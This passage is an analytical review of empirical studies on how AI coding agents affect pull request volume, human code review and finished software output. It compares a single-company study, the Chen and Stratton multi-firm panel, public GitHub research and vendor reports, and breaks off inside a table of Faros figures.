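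The calculation's baseline is weak because growth in volume is measured against January to April 2025, but the paper gives no date for the 39%. Its supplement mentions a peak of about 48% before the target, measured among merged pull requests only. If the starting share was 48%, the number of substantively reviewed changes grew by a factor of about 1.4, slightly less than the number of reviewers did. With either figure, it grew about half as fast as merges.

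This suggests that review capacity limited how much code people at the company read carefully, but not how much they merged. The company mostly responded to the excess pull requests by letting reviewers read less closely and letting more changes through without human review.

But the pattern has other possible explanations. Review bots wrote about half of all comments on pull requests by the company's developers. They may have pointed out problems such as a missing test or an unclear name before a colleague looked, which would leave the colleague less to add. The average number of lines in a pull request also rose by about 16%, so if the ones with comments grew like the rest, each reviewer was commenting on changes that added up to more lines than before. It is unknown whether reviewers read all of those lines. Records of reading time, like those Google's researchers collected from their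 review tool, would help answer that, but the company's data contain none.

The company's priorities, as well as its capacity, may have limited code review. The reviewers were mostly engineers with their own code to write, and the company had announced a target for merged pull requests but, as far as the paper reports, none for careful reviews. If AI saved an engineer five hours a week, she had a clear reason to use them for another pull request. If the company had rewarded reviewing, it might have got more than three commented reviews a month from the same people.

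### Slower review of AI-authored changes

After the target, AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month with similar numbers of lines and files. The discount-code fix took 26 hours in that phase, so a comparable AI-authored change would take about 31. The total time from first commit to merge or close was 22% longer for AI-authored pull requests.

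These pull requests received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues infer that reviewers engaged with them more, since buggy code would have gone back to its author more often. The elapsed time could also mean that reviewers took longer to return to a change they had started reading. Or developers may have given AI tasks that were harder to review for reasons not reflected in the number of lines.

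When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI label made no measurable difference to whether one got any human review. As the total number of pull requests grew, the share reviewed by a human fell for both labelled and unlabelled ones.

The delay also shows up across the whole company. The 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge or close reached about 66 hours for all pull requests in 2025, then fell in early 2026. For substantively reviewed pull requests, it rose from about 63 hours to 114, then settled at around 73. Careful review was therefore still slower than before the increase, and the overall figure improved only because a much smaller share of pull requests received careful review.

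### Whether quality suffered

The available figures show no sharp deterioration in the quality of changes. If less careful review had let many bad changes through, developers should have had to undo or repair more of them, but the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work stayed about the same. At April 2026 usage, developers opened an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The share of pull requests that were eventually merged slipped from 91% to 85%.

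The merge rate fell by only six percentage points, but the number of unmerged pull requests grew about fivefold, because they went from 9% to 15% of a much larger total. Reviewers may have turned down more work, which would suggest that review still worked, or authors may have dropped drafts more readily because drafts now take little effort to produce.

He and colleagues also checked how often a developer whose pull request was merged opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored changes than after others. But busy developers open more pull requests of every kind, and a new feature also followed 4.8 points more often. The difference between these two increases is far from statistically significant, and the result after two weeks is similar. Developers were busier after AI-authored changes, but they did not spend a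 noticeably larger share of their effort on bug fixes.

This test counts only errors that the same person notices and fixes quickly, so it misses a bug that a colleague fixes or a customer finds three months later. The revert rate also depends on somebody noticing that a change was bad. AI-authored pull requests were also less likely to be reverts themselves, but that reflects which changes people use AI to write, not how often AI-written code is later reverted.

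The study did not include the company's records of incidents, such as outages and security failures. Even if the rate of serious errors per pull request stayed constant, tripling merges would roughly triple the number of errors, and more frequent failures would make the service worse for customers. The study did not measure maintainability either. The codebase grew by more than half in about two years, while people commented on a falling share of the changes. If fewer engineers now understand each part, they will have more difficulty when they need to change that code, probably after the study's last month.

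The data also don't measure what the added code was worth. The company deploys pull requests automatically, so merged changes reach the running product without waiting for a weekly release. But the researchers had no records from the issue tracker, so they could not tell how many requested features were finished or whether customers used them. The company may have delivered twice as much value per engineer, or only a little more value with a lot more code.

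### Why the result is an upper bound

He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an average for the industry. The company had enthusiastic leadership, unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, where the gains were concentrated. It also had a public target that encouraged people to produce more of what the study counted. A bank with thirty-year-old software and a fixed AI budget would probably see a smaller increase.

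The argument applies to the number of pull requests but is less convincing for the effects on review, which depend on what a company permits. This company let silent approvals and automated reviews take up most of the extra volume. A stricter employer might have kept careful reading at 39% and merged far less. The researchers recommend that companies set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and decide in advance what a machine may approve without a human.

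One company's results cannot show which of these outcomes is common. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a multi-firm study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton. In that study, pull requests rose by only 23% and the time to review and merge them rose by 49%, with no statistically significant gain in completed software.

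## Hundreds of firms before and after coding agents

The figures TechRadar reported come from the August 2026 version of a working paper by two Harvard economists. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares how 718 companies worked before and after they adopted AI coding tools. Chen and Stratton first circulated the paper in January. They found no measurable gain in finished software in the August version, but reported a gain of borderline statistical significance in the 14 November revision.

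### How the study dates adoption

The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The company combines personnel records, code histories from systems such as GitHub, tasks from issue trackers such as Jira, calendars, and usage logs for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The August version covers about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content.

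Chen and Stratton use the issue trackers to follow work further than He and colleagues could. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in production. They also count resolved epics, Jira's name for whole projects or features.

In an earlier post on the Jellyfish website, Chen and Stratton treated the day a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor as its adoption date. The paper adds Claude Code and estimates the effects of assistants and agents separately, so a company that bought Copilot in 2023 and Claude Code in 2025 can have two adoption dates. Licence dates are less exact for agents, because products such as Cursor offer both assistants and agents.

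The whole firm counts as an adopter from its adoption date, even if only a few engineers use the tool. If 40% of engineers use an agent and each of them opens 50% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by only 20%. Chen and Stratton say this is probably why the gains they measured are at the low end of what other researchers have found.

Like He and colleagues, Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, but they compare firms instead of developers. This avoids one weakness of the single-company study, where the keenest developers could start first. The design still assumes that early and late adopters would have changed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on purchasing procedures. Before a company buys a tool, it gathers information, checks security, gets legal approval and often runs a pilot, and the time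 this takes plausibly has little to do with how fast the company is growing. But a company that can approve a new tool in a month may also be quicker to change its other working habits.

The comparison group also becomes very small towards the end. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), 95% of the firms had agents by the end of the August data, which leaves about 36 of the 718 without them. A firm in its first months of using agents can be compared with many later adopters, but few remain once it has used them for a year.

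### What changed between August and November

Assistants had little effect. In the August version, firms that adopted them produced 12% more lines of code, 9% more commits and 5% more pull requests, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects on all three, and those effects grew in the November revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarized that revision in his newsletter, and the November figures for agents in this table are the ones he gives:

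| | August version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Data end | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Workers | About 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review latency | +49%, from submission to merge | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
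| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| People's work | Share of employees who review: +14% | Review labour: +43.4%; coding labour: −22.7% |
| Firms using AI review tools | 80% | 79.1% |

The two latency figures have different end points, so the difference between 49% and 56.1% does not show that review slowed further. The 14% and 43.4% figures are not comparable either, because one counts reviewers and the other measures how much they review.

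The change in resolved issues matters most. The November estimate of 13.7% lies outside the range of plausible values in the August version. "Agents add no finished software" was a fair summary of the August result, although the data were also consistent with a gain of, say, 8%. The November result suggests that finished work probably rose, by about two-fifths as much as pull requests did.

The two results may still describe the same process. In August, resolved issues could have risen by up to 12%, about half of the 23% gain in pull requests, so the two-fifths ratio found in November was possible then too. In the production function that Demirer and colleagues use, with one human stage, their elasticity of 0.25 and an illustrative θ of 0.5, output rises by 9% when code rises by 23%, and by 13% when code rises by 35.7%. Other values would fit as well, so this does not confirm the model, but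 a weak-link process could have produced both a null result in August and a small gain in November.

The estimates may have grown for several reasons. Firms count as adopters from their first licence, so later data include heavier use as well as better models. The sample also lost 63 firms, while the number of work events rose by almost half even though the period grew only from 63 to 68 months. Agents that commit code constantly may account for some of the additional events, but such a large increase suggests that the revision also counts different records. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from which firms and events the revision includes.

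In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in average employment linked to agents, although engineers did different work. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. Their estimate for engineers alone is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

### More changes, and more of them sent back

Chen and Stratton attribute the bottleneck to agents producing more pull requests, a larger share of which need correction before they can merge. In the August data, the share of pull requests that human reviewers sent back nearly doubled. Since the total number of pull requests also rose by 23%, reviewers sent back nearly two and a half times as many as before.

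Corrections add to reviewers' work because someone has to read the change again. Suppose reviewers used to send back 10% of pull requests and now send back 20%, and a corrected version is as likely to fail as a first one. Where 100 pull requests used to arrive and need about 111 readings, 123 now arrive and need about 154. The reviewing work has grown by 38%, although the number of pull requests has grown by only 23%.

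The size of the pull requests explains little of this, because lines of code and pull requests rose by similar amounts, which works out to about 6% more lines per pull request in both versions. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated, concludes that poor drafts are a bigger problem than volume, so adding reviewers may treat the wrong cause. That goes a little too far, since a firm with more reviewers would still get through the corrections sooner. But a tool that gets more changes right the first time would reduce the reviewing work.

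The November figures for waiting times fit this explanation. A pull request waits 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the active review then takes 58.5% longer. If reviewers simply had more to get through, one would expect mainly the first wait to grow. Longer active reviews suggest additional rounds of correction, though a reviewer with many open pull requests may also take longer to come back to each one. (Both increases are larger than the 56.1% for the whole period from submission to approval, which is impossible if the three figures cover the same pull requests and the two phases make up the whole. Chen and Stratton probably estimated them on slightly different samples.)

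By Little's law, a firm that submits 100 pull requests a week and takes an average of 7.03 days to merge them has about 100 open at any time. If it submits 123 a week and takes 10.48 days, it has about 184 open. The 10.48 days are probably the average before adoption plus the estimated 3.45 days that agents added relative to firms without them, so a typical firm may not have recorded exactly that average.

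Firms responded by moving people's time towards review. Woodruff estimates that review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, which implies about 6% more reviewing work per pull request. Total working time does not seem to have been the limit. If an engineer used to code for 30 hours a week and review for five, and her hours changed by the estimated percentages, she would now code for about 23 hours and review for about seven, leaving almost five hours for other work. If review holds up finished software, why don't engineers spend those hours on it too?

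In Chen and Stratton's data, according to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. He gives 17.2% as the figure for a randomly chosen reviewer, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the second may simply be the share of reviews done by people who did not know the code. Either way, the data suggest that firms rely heavily on a limited group of reviewers for each part of their software, and an engineer with five free hours can't join that group at once. Pipeline Mag describes an extreme case from Chen and Stratton's interviews, in which only one senior engineer could approve changes on a junior engineer's project and looked at the junior's work about once a week.

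That case also shows that a firm's rules can limit reviewing capacity. Another engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated commits had caused outages at their company, which then required senior approval for all AI-generated code. If many firms introduced such a rule soon after adopting agents, review would slow down and reviewers would send back more changes, even if average code quality had not changed. Adopting agents would still have caused the slowdown, but a firm could remove much of it by letting more people approve code. This account comes from only one of 21 interviews, so it is hard to say how common such rules are.

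### How much of the reviewing AI did

Most of the firms had AI review tools by March 2026, but people still did most of the reviewing. In the August data, AI wrote 23.3% of review comments. Accounts of the paper differ on what a second figure, 10.8%, measures. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* gives it as AI's share of all reviews, while Infobae describes it as the share of pull requests that AI helped review. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* says AI was "responsible for" 10.8% of pull requests, which could mean that AI wrote them. If the first reading is right, an AI review contains on average about two and a half times as many comments as a human one.

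The 35% rise in comments per pull request doesn't necessarily mean that people reviewed more thoroughly, because AI could have written nearly all of the additional comments. If the count includes AI comments, and there were almost none before firms adopted agents, then AI's 23.3% share of the higher total means that human comments per pull request rose by only about 3.5% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035). This calculation is rough because the 23.3% is an average for the whole sample. The doubling in the share of pull requests sent back is better evidence of stricter human review, because Infobae specifies that this figure counts human reviewers.

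### Whether slower review explains the missing output

Chen and Stratton conclude that review limits how much of the additional code becomes finished software. The longer review times alone do not prove this, because a constant delay does not lower the rate at which work is finished.

Suppose a firm goes from 100 pull requests a week to 123, and each takes 3.45 days longer to merge. The delay adds about 61 pull requests to the backlog once. After that, 123 merge every week, assuming they all eventually merge. Over a year, the delay reduces the firm's merges by less than 1%, far too little to cancel a 23% increase.

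If review limits output, it must therefore do so in some other way. Reviewers may reject more changes, or authors may give up on them. Senior engineers may also spend so much time checking other people's pull requests that they finish less of the difficult work only they can do. In that case, review would reduce the number of completed features even if every pull request merged. The shift from coding to reviewing fits this explanation, but the published totals don't show whether the engineers who took on more reviewing also finished fewer projects.

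Resolved issues are a better measure of finished work than pull requests, because a team can't raise the count by splitting one change into three pull requests. But the count could stay flat while output grew if teams wrote larger issues once their engineers had agents. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. So the count probably doesn't miss a big gain from larger issues, at least if the predictions capture the kind of difficulty that agents help with.

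The check can't detect work that never becomes an issue. An engineer who notices a misleading error message may now ask an agent to fix it and open a pull request, where before she would have filed an issue or left it alone. The number of pull requests rises and the product improves a little, but the number of resolved issues stays the same. Adding tests, writing documentation and tidying code can also produce pull requests without resolving issues. Jellyfish named such work as one possible reason why a preliminary version of the study, with 500 companies, found no significant increase in features shipped.

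The company also listed other steps that might hold up delivery, including requirements, design, testing, deployment and coordination between teams. Several of these could produce the same gap between pull requests and resolved issues. If product managers describe 20 tasks for the next two weeks, a team will resolve about 20 issues however fast it writes code. Because an issue counts as resolved only after deployment, slow testing would limit the number of resolved issues even if reviewers approved everything immediately. One senior engineer told Chen and Stratton that there is only ever one bottleneck, and that it moves elsewhere when coding gets faster.

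The study shows clearly that agents slow review down, but its evidence that slow review causes most of the gap in finished work is weaker. A firm that gained reviewers for some unrelated reason would be a better test. If the number of issues it resolved then rose while planning and testing stayed the same, review had been limiting that number.

The sample is also limited to Jellyfish customers, whose managers want to measure engineering work. Woodruff suspects that such companies are more disciplined than most. They are fairly large too, with about 1,100 engineers per firm in the November data, although this includes people who left during the five and a half years. A start-up with eight programmers may have no formal approval rules or separate group of senior reviewers. These differences don't undermine the comparison among Jellyfish customers, but they make the size of the effect a poor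 guide to companies that work very differently.

The firms' customers do not seem to have received worse software. In the November revision, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate is slightly negative. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the faults in the additional code. Agents may also be fixing some bugs before anybody reports them, or users may not have found the new ones yet. The paper has no data on production incidents, which matter more than the number of reports when a single fault can take down a payment system.

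### The simulation to 2031

Chen and Stratton end the November revision by using their model to project software output to 2031. The model covers both the amount of code AI helps produce and the quality of that code when it reaches reviewers. If review continues at its present pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its present level. Over five years, that is growth of roughly 10% a year in the first case and 35% in the second.

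Output levels off in the first case, which suggests that "present pace" means a fixed speed, since output would keep growing if review improved even slowly. The ceiling of about 1.58 times present output is plausible because it lies between the ceilings that Demirer and colleagues' formula gives for elasticities of 0.25 and 0.5 (with θ at 0.5).

The larger figure, 341.4%, assumes that coding keeps getting faster for five years, that reviewers keep up without missing more errors, and that no other step becomes a bottleneck. Product managers would need to specify over four times as much useful work, and test and deployment systems would have to handle it. Because these conditions are demanding, the figure is better read as a measure of how strongly the model depends on review than as a forecast.

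Woodruff worries that managers will respond to the number by making review faster in appearance only. They could let a machine approve more changes or set a target for the time to merge, and the time to approval would fall just as it would with better tools and smaller changes. But developers would later have to fix the faults that nobody caught, so the output of finished software would not grow as the simulation suggests. Improving AI-generated code is a safer way to reduce reviewers' work. Infobae reports that Chen and Stratton think much of the bottleneck could disappear if this code improves enough to need less manual review, although their data to March 2026 show no such improvement.

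### Stricter review on average, thinner review at one company

At the company that He and colleagues followed, human reviewers commented on a falling share of pull requests, and more changes merged without any human review. Nearly the opposite happened in Chen and Stratton's panel, where reviewers sent more changes back and firms put more labour into review. Woodruff had written that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp when output triples. After reading the revision the next day, Woodruff withdrew the claim because the typical firm in the panel seemed to respond by reviewing more carefully.

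Pull requests in the panel rose by only 23% in one version and 35.7% in the other, while at the single company they grew to 3.1 times their earlier number. A firm can handle a third more pull requests if its engineers spend some of the time they save on reviewing. Finding enough people who know the code well enough to review three times as many would be much harder. Perhaps firms review more strictly while the increase is moderate and start to skip reviews once it becomes overwhelming. If so, the panel's firms may come to resemble the single company as they use agents more.

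The single company's rules also encouraged less thorough review. It had a target for merged pull requests, so an engineer who sent a colleague's change back delayed progress toward that target, and some changes eventually needed only an AI's approval. A firm with no such target, or one that requires senior approval after an outage, gives its reviewers different incentives. These differences in rules could explain much of the contrast even without the difference in volume.

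The panel may include similar companies that the averages don't show. If review time rose from 7 to 17 days at half the firms and fell to 4 at the other half because they approved changes with little reading, the average would still rise to 10.5. The share of pull requests sent back can likewise double on average even if some firms send back hardly any. Sorting the firms by growth in pull requests and comparing the share of silent approvals in each group would help show whether the panel includes such firms.

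Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured review. He and colleagues report how the company's reviews changed over time, which includes any industry-wide trend. Chen and Stratton's design subtracts such trends. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 repositories where agents had become active, and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so she attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Some of the comparison developers may have used AI that left no trace, which would make AI's effect look smaller. If review is becoming less thorough everywhere, firms that adopted agents in Chen and Stratton's panel could be stricter than firms without agents and still review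 less carefully than they did in 2022.

Although the two studies' headline results differ, in both of them review took longer when people looked closely at AI's work. The studies differ mainly in how many changes people reviewed that closely.

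## Evidence from public GitHub projects

Outsiders can't check company records like those behind the last two studies. On GitHub, anyone can read the code in a public pull request and see who commented on, approved and merged it. But the people in these records range from paid engineers to hobbyists who work alone, so the results are harder to apply to a firm.

### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Their weak-link model predicts that gains from AI coding tools shrink on the way to finished software. They combined public code histories up to March 2026 with confidential Microsoft records of who used GitHub Copilot. For other tools, they relied on traces in public code, counting a developer as a Claude Code user from the developer's first edit to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the tool. The working paper has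 not gone through peer review.

The researchers used a matched event study. If a developer adopted Claude Code on a day in June 2025, they paired her with a developer who hadn't adopted it, had been about as active over the preceding weeks and opened a pull request at the same time of year in 2024. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's earlier average, and the difference between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. Using the year before keeps developers who were quietly using AI in 2025 out of the comparison group. But anything else that made people busier in 2025 also counts as an effect of AI.

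People may also try new tools just before a busy stretch. To see how much that matters, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that involves no AI. About half a year after adoption, Docker adopters were making 23% more commits, while adopters of interactive agents were making 109% more. A busy stretch could therefore explain some of the rise in commits but not most of it.

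The table shows the estimated percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the sum of the three effects, though some sums are slightly off because of rounding.

| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
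| Pull requests opened | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | Not measured | 30 |

The study's headline figures of 40%, 140% and 180% more commits are rounded running totals of the third row. The autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group was followed through all three generations of tools.

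The same addition gives about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The 30% excludes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Excluding them from commits too still leaves a large gap, with 145% more commits and 30% more releases. The gap was even larger for some tools. Codex users, for example, opened 62% more pull requests of their own, but their releases hardly changed.

These averages give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although together they make only 11% more commits. Among people who adopted interactive agents, the least active quarter had averaged 0.4 commits a week and more than tripled that, while the most active quarter increased theirs by 62%. Full-time programmers therefore probably gained much less than these averages.

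Demirer and colleagues estimate their elasticity of substitution, 0.25, by fitting the production function to the autocomplete column alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The same fit gives a value of about 0.75 for θ, the response of a stage's output to its input. With these values, even unlimited code would raise output by at most 59% at the next stage and by only about 9% after all five stages from lines to releases. Autocomplete users, who more than tripled their line count, had already reached that limit.

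Interactive agents raised releases by more than 9%, which is consistent with the researchers' view that agents also help people prepare commits and pull requests. But the researchers fit two parameters to only five numbers and assume that both parameters are the same at every stage. They call the result suggestive.

### Whether review explains the gap

In the model, human effort at each stage includes checking, coordination and design decisions, all from the developer herself, so the 0.25 does not estimate how well code can replace review by a colleague. The data can't separate these activities either. Demirer and colleagues count pull requests when somebody opens them and don't measure what reviewers do next.

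Much of the gap between commits and releases seems to arise after review. Apart from commits in agents' own pull requests, the data cover only commits on repositories' main branches, which someone has already merged or the author added directly without a pull request. Interactive agents raised these main-branch commits by 109% and releases by only 20%, and waiting for approval to merge can't directly explain the difference. Review could still contribute indirectly, for example if maintainers spend so much time on other people's pull requests that they have none left to prepare a release.

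The release count can also rise when no project is releasing more often. For each developer and week, it is the number of projects that published a release among those she had worked on in the previous twelve weeks, so it goes up if she starts contributing to another project that releases every week. Calculating a percentage also requires at least one release before adoption, which excludes nearly nine in ten people who adopted agents. The results therefore omit anyone who used an agent to finish and publish her first program.

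Planning and testing also come between a commit and a release. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them. He recommended moving resources to the end of the process, including merging, releasing and maintaining software, but did not single out review.

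Demand is another limit, and faster review would not remove it. Developers published roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store between 2023 and early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of these apps weren't good enough, or users never found them.

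Since early 2025, the number of pull requests merged each month in public GitHub repositories has grown faster than its earlier trend. Review may well be slowing individual projects, but it hasn't stopped total merges from accelerating.

### Experienced developers after Copilot

If a few people who know a project well have to review more code, their own work may suffer. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu et al., 2025) looks for this effect in open-source projects after the introduction of Copilot. It uses a difference-in-differences design and distinguishes each project's experienced core developers from its less experienced, peripheral contributors.

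Productivity rose overall, mainly because peripheral developers produced more. Code written after the adoption of AI also needed more rework to meet the projects' standards, and this work fell to the core developers. They reviewed 6.5% more code, while their own output of original code fell by 19%. (The same figure appears in a randomized trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, but that trial measured how experienced developers performed when they used AI themselves.)

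The additional reviewing is probably too small to explain the whole fall in core developers' coding. Suppose a core developer used to write code for 20 hours a week and review for ten. If her writing time fell by 19%, she lost 3.8 hours, but 6.5% more reviewing would take only 39 minutes at the old pace. Reviewing would fill the lost time only if each piece of code took about 30% longer to review. For someone who reviewed for 20 hours and wrote for ten, 3% longer would be enough. The added rework makes longer reviews plausible, but core developers may also have written less because newcomers with Copilot now handled the routine jobs.

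Copilot began as an autocomplete tool, so these results may not apply to agents. Later studies also report better results for experienced developers. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and has raised quarterly output by 3.6%. Experienced developers benefited, but those early in their careers did not gain significantly.

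Both findings could be true. Daniotti and colleagues study how much developers gain from AI, while Xu and colleagues study what happens to a project's core members as its contributors adopt AI. An experienced programmer may write more code with AI in her own repositories and still lose time reviewing newcomers' code in a project she maintains.

In the repositories that Awan studied, developers' own coding effort stayed about the same after agents became active. The largest change was that pull request descriptions became 77% longer, which could save reviewers some work or give them more to read. The evidence that AI makes experienced developers write less code therefore comes mostly from the Copilot period, and these later studies don't confirm it.

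### What happens to agents' pull requests

Studies of individual pull requests show that maintainers generally accept AI-written ones less often than human-written ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than human pull requests from the same developers. Because the developers were the same, the difference can't be due only to maintainers' trust in well-known contributors. According to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), the sample included 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 open-source projects.

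A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also summarizes work by Ehsani and colleagues, who went through rejected agent pull requests by hand. In most cases, reviewers had abandoned the pull request, it duplicated other work, or it failed the build or the tests. Of these reasons, abandonment most clearly suggests a shortage of reviewers, though a maintainer may also ignore a pull request that isn't worth answering.

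Hindi and colleagues found that code that did not work properly was the main reason for rejection among pull requests that had review comments. Most rejected pull requests were closed without any comment on the code itself, so the record often doesn't show why they were rejected.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives more detail on five projects, including Airbyte and Cal.com, in the first half of 2025. The last row of the table follows from the rows above it.

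| | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,059 | 953 |
| Review or comment from another account | 89% | 95% |
| Approval from another account | 35% | 53% |
| Share of approved pull requests merged | 95% | 96% |
| Share of unapproved pull requests merged | 12% | 61% |
| Share of all pull requests merged | 41% | 80% |

Among pull requests that somebody else had approved, those written by agents merged about as often as those written by humans. Agents' pull requests merged less often overall, partly because fewer of them were approved and partly because many human pull requests merged without anyone else's approval. In 88% of those human cases the author merged the pull request, so authors merged about a quarter of all human pull requests this way.

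If only approved pull requests could merge, the acceptance rates would be 33% for agents and 51% for people, a gap of 18 percentage points instead of 39. Merges without approval therefore account for more than half of the original gap. Raw acceptance rates greatly exaggerate how hard reviewers in these projects were on agents.

In other repositories, people helped review fewer than half of the pull requests that received any review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma et al., 2026) compared pull requests by AI agents and by humans within the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed by a person or AI. Of these, AI alone reviewed 58%, people and AI together reviewed 34%, and people alone reviewed 8%. For reviewed pull requests by humans, the figures were 53%, 22% and 25%.

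People took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests and 31% of all the human ones, so they were no more likely to ignore an agent's pull request than a colleague's. The rest of both kinds had only automated reviews or none. The AI label also made no measurable difference at the company that He and colleagues followed, although human reviews were much more common there.

About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on human pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes much of this human involvement as steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. Steering and reviewing can overlap, since a reviewer who tells an agent to handle an empty input may have found the problem by reading the code carefully. Research cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when people examine AI-generated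 code, they go through more rounds of review than with human-written code. This is consistent with the additional corrections that Chen and Stratton found in firms.

It is also unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. If an engineer gives a task to Copilot's autonomous agent, a bot account opens the pull request, so her approval comes from a second account. If she gives the same task to Codex, the pull request opens in her own name, and she appears to be checking her own work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) discusses this ambiguity. If the agent counts as the author, the person who started it is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common in agents' pull requests than it was in human ones. If that person counts as the author, many of these reviews are not independent.

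### What a fast merge can mean

An agent's pull request may merge within minutes because the change was easy, so a quick merge doesn't rule out review as an obstacle. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that larger changes were less likely to merge for every agent that Destefanis and colleagues studied. Average merge times are therefore based disproportionately on small changes.

The author may also have merged the pull request without waiting for anybody, as people often did in the five projects *Merged, Not Measured* covers. That could be sensible in a project she owns, but it doesn't show how quickly another person could have reviewed the change. Or nobody may have looked at it closely. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, and merging a change without review takes no reviewing time.

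A tool's design also affects the measured time from opening a pull request to merging it. Copilot's autonomous agent puts its work into a draft pull request while it is still coding, so this time can include the agent's work. Codex can finish a task before it returns a pull request. If both agents take 20 minutes to write the same fix and a person then approves each one after five minutes, the measured time may be 25 minutes for Copilot and five for Codex.

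A Codex user could read the code for half an hour before opening a pull request, then merge it within a minute. On GitHub, it would look as if she had barely read it. A fairer test would compare changes of similar size that someone other than the requester approved, and would also count how many were later reverted.

### Applying these results to firms

Volunteers can leave a pull request unanswered permanently, and nobody can order them to review it, whereas an employer can shift staff time to review, as the firms in Chen and Stratton's panel did. Abandoned pull requests are therefore probably a bigger obstacle in volunteer projects than in companies. But a volunteer project can usually turn down an unwanted feature, while a company may have promised it to a customer.

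Many public repositories have no second person to review code. The developers studied by Demirer and colleagues made about nine commits for each pull request they opened before they adopted agents. One pull request can contain several commits, but a ratio this high suggests that a lot of code never went through a pull request. A lack of reviewers can't delay that code, so results from these developers may understate how much review limits output at a company that requires approval for every change.

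Undetected AI use makes human and AI-written pull requests look more alike than they are. By early 2026, Claude Code had signed or authored more than 5% of commits in public repositories, not counting AI-assisted work that developers committed under their own names. This may be one reason Duma and colleagues' figures for human participation are so close for the two kinds of pull requests.

Public GitHub data covers little of the work in private repositories. Demirer and colleagues compared their method with internal GitHub data for November 2025 and found that it had identified only 24% of the people who used autonomous agents. The rest probably include many employees who use agents only on their company's code. Releases are also a poor measure of what such employees deliver, because a company that updates its website ten times a day doesn't need to publish releases on GitHub.

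Public projects run by companies, such as Airbyte and Cal.com, are closer to ordinary commercial work because they have paid staff and a product to sell. But GitHub doesn't record what other work their reviewers put off to read a change.

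## Figures from analytics vendors and from companies themselves

Two of the most quoted figures on AI and code review are that developers who use AI merge 98% more pull requests and that reviewing them takes 91% longer. Both come from Faros, a company that sells software for tracking and managing engineering work. Faros published *The AI Productivity Paradox* in July 2025 and summarizes the findings in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It followed with a larger report, *The Acceleration Whiplash*, in 2026.

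| Change from low to high AI adoption | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 10,000 | 22,000 |
| Teams | 1,255 | Over 4,000 |
| Date of analysis | June 2025 | March 2026 |
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
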